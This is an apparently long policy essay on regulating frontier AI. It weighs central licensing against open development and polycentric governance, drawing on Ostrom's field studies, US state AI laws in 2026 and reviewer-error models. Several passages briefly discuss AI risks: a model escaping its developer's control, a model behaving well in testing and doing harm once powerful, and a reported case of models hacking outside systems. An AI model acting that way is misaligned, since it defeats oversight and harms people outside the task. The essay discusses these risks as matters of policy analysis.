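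Howard would rather regulate risky uses, hold people liable for the harm they do, and support the open publication of powerful models. But if full access is as useful as he says, it would also be very useful to someone planning mass murder. He answers that most people are not malicious and that defenders would have the same tools, which helps only if defending is about as easy as attacking. He also claims that developing a model harms nobody until someone uses it, which ignores the possibility that a model escapes its developer's control. And he thought there was plenty of time, citing an estimate that transformative general AI had a less than 1 per cent chance of arriving by 2043, but that figure is hard to rely on after three years of rapid progress.

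In a 2026 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, offered a partial answer to the worry about power. He argues that a regulator need not control the technology it approves. The US Federal Aviation Administration doesn't build the aircraft it certifies, and the Food and Drug Administration doesn't have to make the drugs it approves. AI companies could keep competing and keep their trade secrets from one another while a neutral government body judged whether each dangerous step was safe enough. The power to approve or block a technology is worrying in itself, but governments already have it over many technologies.

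This addresses the worry about Howard's licensing board fairly well, since officials who do not have a model cannot use it to dominate anyone. It does less about the approved companies, which would still have something nobody else could get. Carlsmith also thinks the separation would be much harder to maintain between rival states, which have no neutral party to trust with their secrets.

### Whether anyone could correct the mistakes

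Howard fears that a bad rule could last for decades if somebody profited from it, as happened with leaded petrol. Kapoor and Narayanan expect the rules to grow, because a government that wants to keep a capability scarce has to restrict more as training gets cheaper. It might start by restricting open weights, then limit customers' access to strong models and even researchers' movement between countries. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of such restrictions to say in advance where they would stop, which seems fair.

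Yet one of their examples suggests that democracies can reverse security measures. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed guaranteeing officials a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released an encryption program. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually undid the restrictions. Such reversals are not guaranteed, since Americans accepted the growth of FBI surveillance that followed terrorist attacks with dynamite.

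Frontier developers are in a better position to force one than Scott's peasants were. A Soviet peasant who objected to collectivization risked deportation, while an AI company can sue, lobby and talk to journalists. Because these companies are few, rich and vocal, officials are unlikely to miss their complaints. The greater danger is that officials listen too closely and write rules that suit the largest companies, which Howard also warns about. Volunteers who publish open models have far less money for lawyers, so the comparison with the peasants fits them better.

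How a rule came about also affects how easily anyone can correct it. Kapoor and Narayanan use three tests for how "extraordinary" a government intervention is:

- whether it acts on harms that nobody has yet demonstrated;
- whether it restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm;
- whether it bypasses the normal process of government.

The more of these apply, the stronger the justification must be. The American government's use of export controls against two Anthropic models in June fits at least the last two. A licensing law that Congress debated and passed would not bypass normal government, and the public could read it. On this point, such a law looks safer than the de facto licensing the United States has now.

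### Whether society could cope without central control

Some of the best evidence for the fifth premise comes from computer security. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no human could match. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that these tools mostly helped defenders, who have better access to their own systems than attackers do. Software makers also paid outsiders to report flaws and got better at distributing fixes. The transition was rough, and for a while fifteen-year-olds could knock major shopping sites offline. The same essay recommends measures against biological weapons that help whether or not the attacker used AI, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

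The authors admit that resilience is hard to put into practice because it takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, which the US government is not known for handling well. The critics' alternative therefore requires more people in government to do their jobs well than a simple restriction would.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white, for beneficial technologies, or grey, for mixed or moderately harmful ones. The urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. For example, if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, and even one person in a million were willing to destroy a city whatever the punishment, civilization could not survive.

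Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines this condition by three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from carrying out illegal acts.
- No reliable mechanism exists for solving the most serious problems between states.
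- People have such varied motives that a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

He thinks nobody could change human motives enough to remove the danger. A general solution would therefore need extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software analyses the recordings, and officials investigate anything suspicious. This would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. Governments might have to build such a system before the dangerous invention appeared, because they could have only hours or days of warning.

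A more complete scheme of legibility would be hard to design. But Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and doesn't say whether he favors the remedy overall. He warns that a world government would be a single point of failure, because if a harmful ideology took hold there, people might never get the chance to try something better. He also describes partial measures for particular dangers, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, which is much closer to licensing than to the tags.

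Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, writes in *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025) that Bostrom's paper is probably her least favourite on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future). She borrows the writer Virginia Postrel's distinction between dynamism, a world of constant discovery and competition, and stasis, a regulated world that values stability and control. Toner does not think AI safety is inherently "stasist", but she sees the tendency in nonproliferation, in the common preference for having only a few leading AI projects, and in the 2023 campaign for licensing. In August 2023 she helped organize two workshops on how licensing might work, and the organizers concluded that it was not feasible, at least at that time.

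She makes three objections to Bostrom. The first is that if black balls exist, humanity is probably doomed anyway. The second is that people who focus on black balls tend to ignore how bad their solutions would be in a world without any. The third is that many technologies are probably dark grey, with a risk that depends on the society around them, so treating them all as black is a mistake. The first objection is weak, since even a small chance of survival would be worth having. The other two are strong, and they apply to any regime whose designers plan only for the worst case. Universal surveillance might also radicalize some of the people it was supposed to catch.

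Toner thinks the danger remains despite these objections. Catastrophic misuse of AI, or AI that humans cannot control, could permanently end an open future, so somebody has to prevent both. But preventing them by massively concentrating power would also be a failure. She says she has no real solution, but she favours transparency, protection for whistleblowers and independent audits, because these help people act on their own knowledge and criticize those in charge. She would also accept some friction before developers openly publish frontier models.

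One reply to Toner is based on her own values. People can experiment and make long-term commitments only if the rules they live under stay stable for a while, and very rapid technological change can prevent that. Freedom for AI developers may therefore reduce everyone else's freedom. On this view, a society can welcome more housing and cheaper energy, whose effects are fairly predictable, and still insist on deciding collectively whether to build AI that is smarter than people. This seems right, but it leaves open who would make the decision and who could overrule them.

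Resilience relies on learning from failure, which is a deeper problem than weak government. Software makers could improve their security after the worms because they had survived them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI developers to learn similarly about misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its developer's or user's intentions. They expect a system that misreads its instructions to fail first in minor jobs, after which its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They call catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that the true risk may turn out to be zero.

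That expectation fails if a model behaves well during testing and does harm only once it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor recognize this possibility but treat it as an engineering problem. Carlsmith takes it much more seriously. He argues that anyone who accepts that humanity would need to slow AI development to survive some realistic scenarios, but still opposes slowing it, is in effect planning to die in those scenarios.

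Narayanan and Kapoor concede that defending against a superintelligence would require concentrating power and controlling AI centrally. They don't recommend this today, because they are more worried about what people will do with AI, but they want governments to be ready to change course. The fifth premise is therefore plausible for harms that a society can survive and learn from, but unproven for other harms. The critics' argument works much better against a broad regime for ordinary misuse than against a narrow one for dangers that allow no second try.

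### Scott's four conditions and three kinds of regime

Scott thought a full disaster required all four of his conditions. Three proposals for central control of AI differ greatly in how well they fit those conditions.

| Condition | Democratic licensing agency | Global halt on advanced AI | Single government-run AI project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative legibility | Limited to a few companies and their models | Extensive, and greater the longer the halt lasts | High within the project, and possibly across society |
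| High-modernist ideology | Possible, but not necessary | Mostly absent | Likely |
| Authoritarian state | Absent while courts and elections work | Depends on who enforces the halt | Could grow out of the project |
| Weak civil society | Absent | Absent at first in democracies | Increasingly likely |

A licensing agency would collect information on a handful of companies, which is ordinary administration. Its officials might come to believe that passing their tests proves a model safe, and that would be high modernism on a small scale. But they could not impose this belief against the opposition of a court, an elected legislature and an industry with good lawyers. Their worst mistake would probably be to approve a model they should have stopped.

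The global halt is an odd case because its supporters have little of the planners' confidence. Many want to stop because they doubt that experts can control what they are building. Legibility is the bigger problem, because inspectors could begin with large data centres but would have to look for research on much smaller machines as algorithms improved. Carlsmith, who wants governments to have the option of slowing AI, describes the surveillance needed to rule out secret projects as "extremely scary".

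The amount of coercion would depend on whether states joined voluntarily or one dominant power threatened to attack their data centres. Citizens of democracies could still protest, but they could not move to a country outside the halt. A halt of a few years relying mainly on monitoring chips would do fairly well on Scott's test. One lasting decades might require both intrusive surveillance and the force to back it.

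A single government-run project comes closest to the historical cases. Toner says that nearly every "theory of victory" she has heard involves one project building general AI and leaves what happens afterwards for later. That puts a great deal of faith in one plan. The government would both build the AI and judge its safety, so Carlsmith's separation would disappear. Secrecy would shut out independent researchers, and the engineers best able to object might be working for the project.

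Advanced AI could also take over surveillance and enforcement work that governments have needed people to do, and people can refuse. A democracy could therefore start such a project meeting none of Scott's political conditions and end up meeting all four of his conditions. Carlsmith suggests that international regimes divide oversight among several independent bodies and give their powers an expiry date. A single national project would need these protections at least as much.

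### AI companies as planners

The comparison with high modernism may apply to the companies that a regulator would oversee as well as to the regulator. *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (Farrell and Fourcade, 2023) argues that firms now use machine learning, as bureaucracies used filing cabinets, to sort people into categories and act on the results. The paper calls this high-tech modernism.

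The new categories are narrower than a census taker's and adjust automatically as people's behaviour changes, so they discard less information. But people often cannot see the categories they are placed in. When American lenders avoided whole neighbourhoods, mostly poor and Black, anyone who looked at a map could see it and object. A lender that uses machine learning may judge borrowers partly by the average battery level of their phones. Borrowers are unlikely to know this and would find it hard to organize against it.

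Farrell and Fourcade write mostly about online platforms and lenders, so applying their argument to frontier developers takes a further step. In *High Modernism made our world*, Farrell compares the ambitions of 1960s planners with Silicon Valley's belief that algorithms can make the world more efficient and harmonious. He is less sure that the comparison fits language models, which do not work by explicit rules as a planner's scheme does, but do not have metis either.

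AI companies have plenty of data, and some have the planners' confidence. They are far from Scott's worst cases because they have no police and their customers can leave, although leaving achieves less if every competitor uses similar models. But their position weakens the third premise, because power over AI can become concentrated without a regulator. Howard himself describes how companies with the most data and the best models pull ahead. In a country that rejects central oversight, a few unelected organizations may still make the main decisions about AI.

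Farrell and Fourcade also give a reason to want some oversight. They note that platform companies resist when regulators ask for even small changes to their algorithms, because they fear setting a precedent. A regulator that made companies disclose how their systems classify people, and gave those people a way to object, would restore some of the feedback that high-tech modernism removes.

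## Learning from research on polycentric governance

If one regulator knows too little, and having none leaves the main decisions to a few companies, several regulators might do better. This is the appeal of polycentric governance, an idea with decades of field research behind it. Most of that research is about police departments, canals and forests, so its value to an AI regulator depends on what the researchers measured.

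### Police departments, large and small

In the 1950s, American reformers wanted to merge the many small governments that surrounded most big cities. According to Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961), the reformers saw this arrangement as an "organized chaos" and thought a metropolitan area should have one dominant centre, sometimes called "Gargantua". Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren thought that many formally independent governments could work as a system if they took account of one another. The governments might compete for residents, buy services from each other, or use some central body to settle disputes. Researchers would need to do fieldwork to find out whether a particular group of governments did any of this.

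Elinor Ostrom, who was married to Vincent Ostrom, began comparing police departments in 1970. National commissions wanted to eliminate most small departments because they presumed that larger ones worked better. *Using Citizen Surveys to Evaluate the Organization of Policing* (Whitaker, Ostrom and Parks, 1977) describes how researchers tested this in Indianapolis. They chose three independent towns on the edge of the city, each with 12,000 to 16,000 residents and a force of 18 to 25 officers. They matched each town with an adjacent neighbourhood that had similar housing and residents but was patrolled by the Indianapolis department, which had more than 1,100 officers for nearly 500,000 people. All six areas were white and middle-class. The researchers surveyed residents of these areas about crime and the police.

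The large department did no better on any measure. People in its neighbourhoods were victims of crime more often, got help less often and waited longer for it. The cost comparison was less clear. Indianapolis spent $21.33 per head across the city, but the researchers estimated that only $10.72 per head went to the three neighbourhoods, less than the $12.76 the towns spent.

Colleagues repeated the study in Grand Rapids and Nashville and found the same pattern in service. In Grand Rapids the small departments were also cheaper. Police stopped residents at almost identical rates in the matched areas, so the small departments weren't winning approval by stopping fewer people. The researchers also compared two poor Black villages near Chicago with three similar neighbourhoods in the city. Chicago spent about 14 times as much per head, but its residents were no more likely to report good experiences.

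A larger study in St. Louis in 1972 complicates the picture. It covered 44 neighbourhoods and eleven measures. For four of those measures, the table gives the share of neighbourhoods that did better than average:

| Measure | 10 officers or fewer (9 areas) | 11 to 76 officers (24 areas) | 436 or 2,200 officers (11 areas) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer residents were victims of crime | 78% | 42% | 45% |
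| More residents thought police responded very rapidly | 33% | 79% | 9% |
| More residents rated the police as outstanding | 44% | 67% | 9% |
| Fewer residents knew someone the police had mistreated | 44% | 46% | 63% |

Medium-sized departments did best on speed and overall rating, and large ones did best on mistreatment. In the smallest and largest groups, a single neighbourhood shifts a figure by about ten points, so only the big gaps mean much.

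These studies are good evidence that merging police departments would not have improved neighbourhood policing. They are weaker evidence for polycentric governance, because they mostly compare small departments with large ones and include little about how neighbouring departments dealt with each other. Ostrom's later work on 80 metropolitan areas is a closer test of polycentric governance, and there the best arrangement depended on the task. Areas with many separate forces on patrol were more efficient, but so were areas where only a few agencies ran radio communications and crime laboratories.

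The findings also proved hard to apply elsewhere. Supporters of community policing drew on them, but *Re-Evaluating Community Policing in a Polycentric System* (2016) cites later research suggesting that community policing was generally ineffective once it spread widely. The article attributes this to strategic interactions between federal, state and local agencies. If that is right, local bodies that work well alone may stop working well when larger ones begin to influence them.

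### Who runs the canals in Nepal

Irrigation offered a cleaner test, because researchers can check whether water reaches the last field on a canal. Ostrom first went to Nepal in the late 1980s to evaluate a government decentralization programme that she later described as among the most centralized in the world. Her team instead compared canals run by farmers with those run by a government agency. They started from 135 existing case studies and visited 80 systems to check the data and fill gaps. A funder worried that the farmers' canals might look better only because they were smaller, so the team added some large farmer-run systems and some small government ones.

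In *How Farmer Managed Irrigation Systems Build Social Capital*, Elinor Ostrom compares 183 irrigation systems run by farmers with 48 run by a government agency. Adequate water predictably reached the far end of 53 per cent of the farmers' systems, compared with 11 per cent of the agency's. The farmers' canals were also in better repair and supported more intensive cropping. The farmers' systems still performed better after the researchers controlled for size, slope and other physical differences. Canals were not randomly assigned to farmers or officials, so other differences may explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it.

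The agency's systems usually had better engineering, and Ostrom thinks this was part of the problem. A traditional dam of stone, mud and wood needs frequent rebuilding, and the farmers nearest the dam can't supply enough labour without help from those at the far end of the canal, who can ask for a fair share of the water in return. Once a government or donor builds a permanent dam, the farmers nearest it no longer need that help, and they water their own fields first. *Popular information*, a summary of her research on the Nobel Prize website, describes many of these projects as failures despite flawless engineering. Lining the canals, by contrast, helped the farmers at the far end because less water leaked away before it reached them.

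Local knowledge matters here too. Bastakoti and Shivakoti (2011) found that farmers who manage their own systems write rules to suit local conditions, while outside officials write most of the rules in agency-run systems. But the problem with the dams was mainly about bargaining power. The farmers at the top surely knew that those at the bottom were short of water, but they no longer had a reason to care.

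This suggests asking whether AI companies need anything from the people who bear the risks of their models. A state with a large market can threaten to fine a company or restrict its sales, but most individuals have much less leverage.

Ostrom did not romanticize the farmers. Some of their systems have failed completely, and others worked for a long time before breaking down.

### Eight design principles

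Ostrom hoped to identify particular rules that made shared resources last. Her team found 27 kinds of rule about who could use a resource and 112 about how they could use it, but no specific rule was consistently associated with success. She found regularities only at a more general level, and published them in 1990 as eight design principles. Three other researchers later examined more than 100 studies that assessed the principles. Two-thirds of the studies confirmed that lasting systems met most of the principles and failed systems did not.

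The table shows how each principle might work on a farmers' canal and how well it fits frontier AI.

| Principle | On a farmers' canal | For frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the users and the resource | Everyone knows which fields the canal serves | Missing once a developer publishes a model's weights |
| Rules that suit local conditions, with costs in proportion to benefits | Farmers who get more water do more repairs | Weak, because developers profit while strangers bear much of the risk |
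| Most people affected can help change the rules | Farmers vote at an annual meeting | Weak, mostly through elections and public consultations |
| Monitoring by users or by people who answer to them | Neighbours notice who opens a gate | Mostly missing while a model is inside a company |
| Penalties that start low and rise for repeat offenders | A small fine comes first | Possible for late reports, but useless after a catastrophe |
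| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | The association hears both sides | Weak, because lawsuits are slow and expensive |
| Government respects users' right to make rules | Officials leave the association alone | Disputed between American states and the federal government |
| Several layers of organization for larger systems | Branch canals have their own committees | Partly present |

Boundaries and monitoring are the hardest to reproduce. Members of an irrigation association know who belongs and can watch one another work. Nobody has a full list of the people who have downloaded an open model, and one developer can't watch a rival's training run. Developers can test each other's models after release, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in a joint exercise in 2025, but that comes too late if the danger arises during training or internal use.

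AI safety also differs from the problem Ostrom's farmers faced. They shared a common-pool resource, which is hard to keep people from using and shrinks as they use it. Protection from a dangerous model is closer to a public good, because one person's safety leaves no less for anyone else. Everyone benefits whether or not they contributed, so small groups have less reason to organize.

Giving more people a say is easier to imagine. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that proposals for regulating AI have so far been top-down, and that lay citizens should hold some of the decision-making power, such as through citizens' assemblies. This would help with the third principle, since an assembly could reasonably decide how much risk a society should accept. But its members would be no more able than the farmers to see what happens inside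 a data centre.

One experiment on shared resources gives reason to worry about lightly enforced AI rules. The economist Juan-Camilo Cardenas and colleagues had Colombian villagers play a game in which they decided how much time to spend harvesting from a forest. In some villages, the players could talk to each other between rounds. In others, an official rule limited harvesting time to the level that was best for the group, with a 1 in 16 chance of inspection each round. The villagers under the rule took more than those who could talk, perhaps because the weakly enforced rule replaced their sense of obligation with a gamble on not getting caught. The size of the effect could be very different for AI companies, partly because antitrust law limits what competitors may agree among themselves.

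### Extending the idea to the climate

In a 2010 article in *Global Environmental Change*, Ostrom applied polycentric governance to climate change, a problem that isn't confined to a small community of users. Greenhouse gases from anywhere affect everyone, so many people had concluded that only a global treaty could control them. Ostrom thought it was a mistake to wait for one. Households, cities and regions make many of the decisions that cause emissions, and they often benefit from cutting emissions, for example through lower heating bills or cleaner air. Their different policies can also serve as experiments that others learn from.

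She still thought global agreements were necessary, and she expected a patchwork of policies to cause problems. Polluting activities might move to places with weaker rules. Some governments would do nothing and benefit from others' efforts, and companies could exploit inconsistent policies and poor certification.

Part of Ostrom's argument for starting locally carries over to AI. A hospital that secures its computers benefits regardless of what other hospitals do, and a state can try an audit rule without waiting for a treaty. With climate change, every tonne of carbon dioxide that a city avoids helps a little, even if its neighbours do nothing. But if one careless AI developer could release something catastrophic, getting nine out of ten developers to behave well might remove much less than nine-tenths of the danger. The argument is therefore strongest for measures that protect the people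 who adopt them, and weakest for preventing a disaster that any one developer could cause.

### What has gone wrong elsewhere

Many researchers have since tested polycentric governance, with mixed results. *Empirical research on polycentric governance* (Baldwin, Thiel and colleagues, 2023) gathered 179 articles published from 2006 to 2020 and examined 112 of them closely. Many of the case studies linked polycentric governance to more sustainable use of resources or a better ability to adapt. Others found it ineffective or harmful, and several from poorer countries found that supposedly polycentric reforms had weakened the authority of local people.

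At least a dozen of the studies associated polycentric governance with higher coordination costs, since someone has to attend the meetings and reconcile the decisions. These costs can fall as participants get used to one another, but they are harder for some participants to bear than others. A large company can follow five regulators at once much more easily than a charity or a small town can.

This makes unequal power worse. At least seven studies found that marginalized groups could be left out, and at least four found that powerful participants could manipulate the system for private gain. Two studies instead found that having many participants helped prevent such manipulation.

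Shared responsibility can also leave work undone. At least eight studies identified weak accountability. In one of them, the political scientist Evan Lieberman examined the response to infectious disease in South Africa. Overlapping authorities there could each leave the work to the others, whereas voters would have known whom to blame if a single health authority had been responsible.

These counts don't show how often each problem occurs, because researchers choose cases that interest them and many of the studies weren't designed to look for these problems. A bigger limitation is that most of the studies covered two years or less, while supporters often recommend polycentric governance because it is supposed to learn and adapt over time. Nearly a dozen studies found experimentation and learning, but at least five warned that neither happens automatically. Learning depends on links between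 the people experimenting.

The few longer-term studies show that polycentric systems can get better or worse over time. Lobster fishers in Maine could change the rules in response to what happened in the fishery. In Nova Scotia, where such feedback was weaker, governance declined. Around Australia's Great Barrier Reef, a series of small changes unintentionally made governance less able to deal with its problems.

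Michael McGinnis, one of Baldwin's co-authors, thinks that admirers of polycentric governance have relied too much on order emerging by itself. In the Ostrom Workshop's short video about this research, *PG sustainability and distributed stewardship*, he argues that such a system's internal dynamics can undermine it, so the participants share a responsibility to look after it. Baldwin and colleagues describe one way this could happen. Participants are free to set up new decision-making bodies, which helps them fill gaps, but the powerful can use the same freedom to create bodies that serve their own interests. Each new body then makes the system harder for weaker groups to follow, which leaves them less able to object to the next one.

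### American AI oversight in December 2026

The United States now has several centres of AI oversight. Three states have passed laws specifically about frontier models:

- California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. It also protects certain employees who raise concerns about such risks.
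- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers, in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million.
- Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is similar but adds yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require them.

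The California and New York laws rely mainly on disclosure. Neither requires a developer to get approval before it releases a model.

The main federal arrangement for safety inside AI companies is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a one-page document that calls for four levels of checks on each company, with roles for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. It also refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing.

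The September document set no dates for these commitments. In early December the companies agreed on some dates with the administration's AI task force, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December each company is supposed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The dates are voluntary, like the commitments themselves, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

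Meanwhile, parts of the federal government have tried to override the states. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In an executive order that December, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considered too burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and New York had opened registration for developers by November 2026.

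Supporters of a federal override have a reasonable case. Companies sell the same models in every state, so fifty incompatible rulebooks would be expensive, and small developers would struggle most. The case would be stronger if the proposed ban on state rules had come with a federal safety law to replace them. Without one, the ban would have removed several regulators and left very little regulation.

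### A system or a set of fragments

Vincent Ostrom's definition of polycentric governance in *Polycentricity* requires formal independence, whereas under decentralization a central government can take back the authority it lends out. American states make their own laws, but Congress can override many of those laws, so states could lose the independence they now have over AI.

Independence alone produces fragmentation. By the 1961 test, independent authorities form a system to the extent that they take account of one another and have a way to settle their conflicts. American AI oversight partly meets this test.

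State lawmakers have certainly read each other's laws. In June 2025 New York's legislature passed a stricter bill that would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought it much closer to California's law, and signed it in December, so a company can probably use much of the same safety framework in both states. So far this looks more like coordination than the expensive patchwork that critics feared.

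But New York copied a law that had not yet taken effect, so it had no results to learn from. Copying can also spread a mistake. Both states impose their main duties only on companies with revenue above $500 million, so a small company with a very dangerous model would escape those duties in both. If that threshold is wrong, both states have made the same mistake, even though their legislatures voted separately.

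Illinois has done something more useful by adding audits, because other states can see what the auditors find and decide whether to require the same. But it will be difficult to tell whether the audits reduce harm. In Indianapolis, each police department served its own neighbourhoods, so researchers could compare them. A frontier model is the same in Chicago and Los Angeles, so Californians will also benefit from an audit that Illinois demanded. For the same reason, one state's rules can protect the whole country if they are strict, or burden it if they are badly designed.

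Some of the overlap covers gaps. If the companies keep to their dates, outside auditors will start work about a year before the Illinois requirement begins. State law may also help where self-policing fails. Basu notes that, on the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A voluntary accord depends on executives to take such warnings seriously, but a California employee covered by the whistleblower protections can also take them to the state.

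The disclosure rules have other gaps. California's officials are allowed to pass incident reports to the federal government but don't have to. New York's shorter deadline could give everyone an earlier warning, but only if New York tells the others. None of the rules settles who decides whether a model is too dangerous to release. The June export controls on two Anthropic models settled that in one case, but outside any published process.

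The federal and state governments are worst at handling conflict with each other. They have mostly argued about whether states may regulate frontier AI at all, which leaves little room to discuss whose rules work better. For cars, the Clean Air Act has taken a middle course for decades. It lets California seek federal permission to set stricter emission standards, which other states may then adopt. Manufacturers face at most two sets of standards, and one state can try something new. A federal AI law could likewise set a minimum and let states go further under certain conditions. But such permission depends on federal politics, and in 2025 Congress and the president revoked several of the permissions California had received.

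The self-undermining dynamic that Baldwin and colleagues describe is also a risk. A company that dislikes a state's rules can ask the federal government to override them, citing its voluntary commitments as proof that the rules are unnecessary. This risk exists even if no company signed the Accord for this reason. The largest developers have lobbyists in Washington and in every state capital that matters to them, while a group of worried citizens in Illinois probably does not.

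The United States has the structure of a polycentric system but only some of the behaviour. The authorities borrow each other's wording, but they have no settled way to pool what they learn or to agree on who will handle a problem that falls between their jurisdictions. The European Union has created a forum for this, the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where representatives of the member states meet. Decker, in *Artificial intelligence governance in the European Union*, argues that the Board can make regulation more responsive. That conclusion rests on a preliminary mapping of who deals with whom, and the EU has delayed important parts of its AI Act, so there has been little chance to test it. American states could set up a similar forum by agreement, without waiting for Congress.

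## Deciding which tasks need a single authority

Regulators who meet in a forum still need a way to divide the work. Some safety tasks go wrong if anyone can act alone, while others go wrong if everyone has to wait for one office. Three simple models from economics and philosophy help distinguish the two kinds. None was designed for AI, so checking whether their assumptions fit is as important as checking their arithmetic.

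### Two reviewers in series or in parallel

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares two ways of organizing people who make mistakes. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval from two offices to go ahead. In a polyarchy, a project that one firm rejects can go to another, and approval from either is enough.

Suppose the projects are AI models awaiting release. Each reviewer passes a safe model 90 per cent of the time and a dangerous one 20 per cent of the time. If both reviewers must approve a model, 81 per cent of safe models pass (0.9 × 0.9) and 4 per cent of dangerous ones (0.2 × 0.2). If one approval is enough, a model fails only when both reject it, so 99 per cent of safe models pass (1 − 0.1 × 0.1) and 36 per cent of dangerous ones (1 − 0.8 × 0.8).

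The two arrangements differ only when the reviewers disagree. With these figures, they disagree on 18 per cent of safe models and 32 per cent of dangerous ones. If 95 of every 100 models submitted are safe, more than nine in ten of the disputed models are safe. Blocking all the disputed models is worthwhile only if releasing a dangerous model does at least 11 times as much harm as releasing a safe one does good. If 99 in 100 are safe, the harm must be about 56 times as great as the good. A model that could help someone start a pandemic easily meets that test, but one that sometimes writes misleading advertisements probably doesn't.

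Blocking a safe model harms the patients, small firms and people defending computer networks who would have used it. Officials can easily overlook this harm, because nobody can point to the benefits of a product that never appeared.

*Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) adds committees, which fall between the two extremes. If any two of three reviewers can approve a model, about 97 per cent of safe models and 10 per cent of dangerous ones pass. Both rates are better than a single reviewer's, but this rule takes three reviews and lets through more than twice as many dangerous models as requiring approval from both of two reviewers.

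These figures assume that reviewers keep the same standards whatever the arrangement, but Sah and Stiglitz show why they might not. An office in a hierarchy knows that another office will also check each project, so it can be more lenient. A firm in a polyarchy knows that nobody will recheck what it accepts, and that other firms have already rejected some of the projects it sees, so it is stricter. The 4 per cent figure is therefore too optimistic if a developer leaves the hard cases to the regulator while the regulator assumes that the developer has dealt with them.

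The model also treats release as a yes-or-no decision, but a developer can give an AI model to defenders first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models this choice and finds that the effect on welfare depends on how far the new AI model is ahead of the previous one, not on its overall capability. Refusing release also doesn't always keep a capability away from attackers, because withholding an AI model delays only people who can't get something similar another way (Commey, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, 2026). In Commey's model, restriction gives attackers an advantage if they find substitutes faster than defenders do. Each of the four release policies Commey compares, from controlled access to minimally restricted open weights, is best under some conditions.

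### When reviewers share a blind spot

The 4 per cent also depends on the reviewers making their mistakes independently. If the second reviewer runs the same test as the first, it will make the same mistakes, and 20 per cent of dangerous models will get through.

Most pairs of reviewers would be somewhere in between. Suppose a shared test decides a fraction *s* of cases for both reviewers, and they judge the rest independently. The share of dangerous models that both pass is then 4 per cent plus 16 per cent times *s*. In this simple set-up, *s* is also the correlation between their errors.

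| Cases decided by a shared test | Dangerous models passed if both must agree | Dangerous models passed if either is enough | Safe models blocked if both must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 36% | 19% |
| A quarter | 8% | 32% | 17% |
| Half | 12% | 28% | 14.5% |
| All | 20% | 20% | 10% |

In the last row, the second reviewer adds nothing except expense and delay.

Research on AI judges, which developers use to grade other models' answers, suggests the problem is serious. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. With a correlation of 0.56, the 4 per cent in the example would become about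 13 per cent. This is only an illustration, because picking the better response is a different task from reviewing a model's safety.

Using judges from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, but Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated between companies as within one. Frontier judges shared far fewer errors with weaker open-weight models. Adding five of these to a panel of six frontier judges made it equivalent to about 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5 per cent of the time, slightly less than the 93.3 per cent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. A regulator choosing a second reviewer therefore has to weigh its independence against its accuracy.

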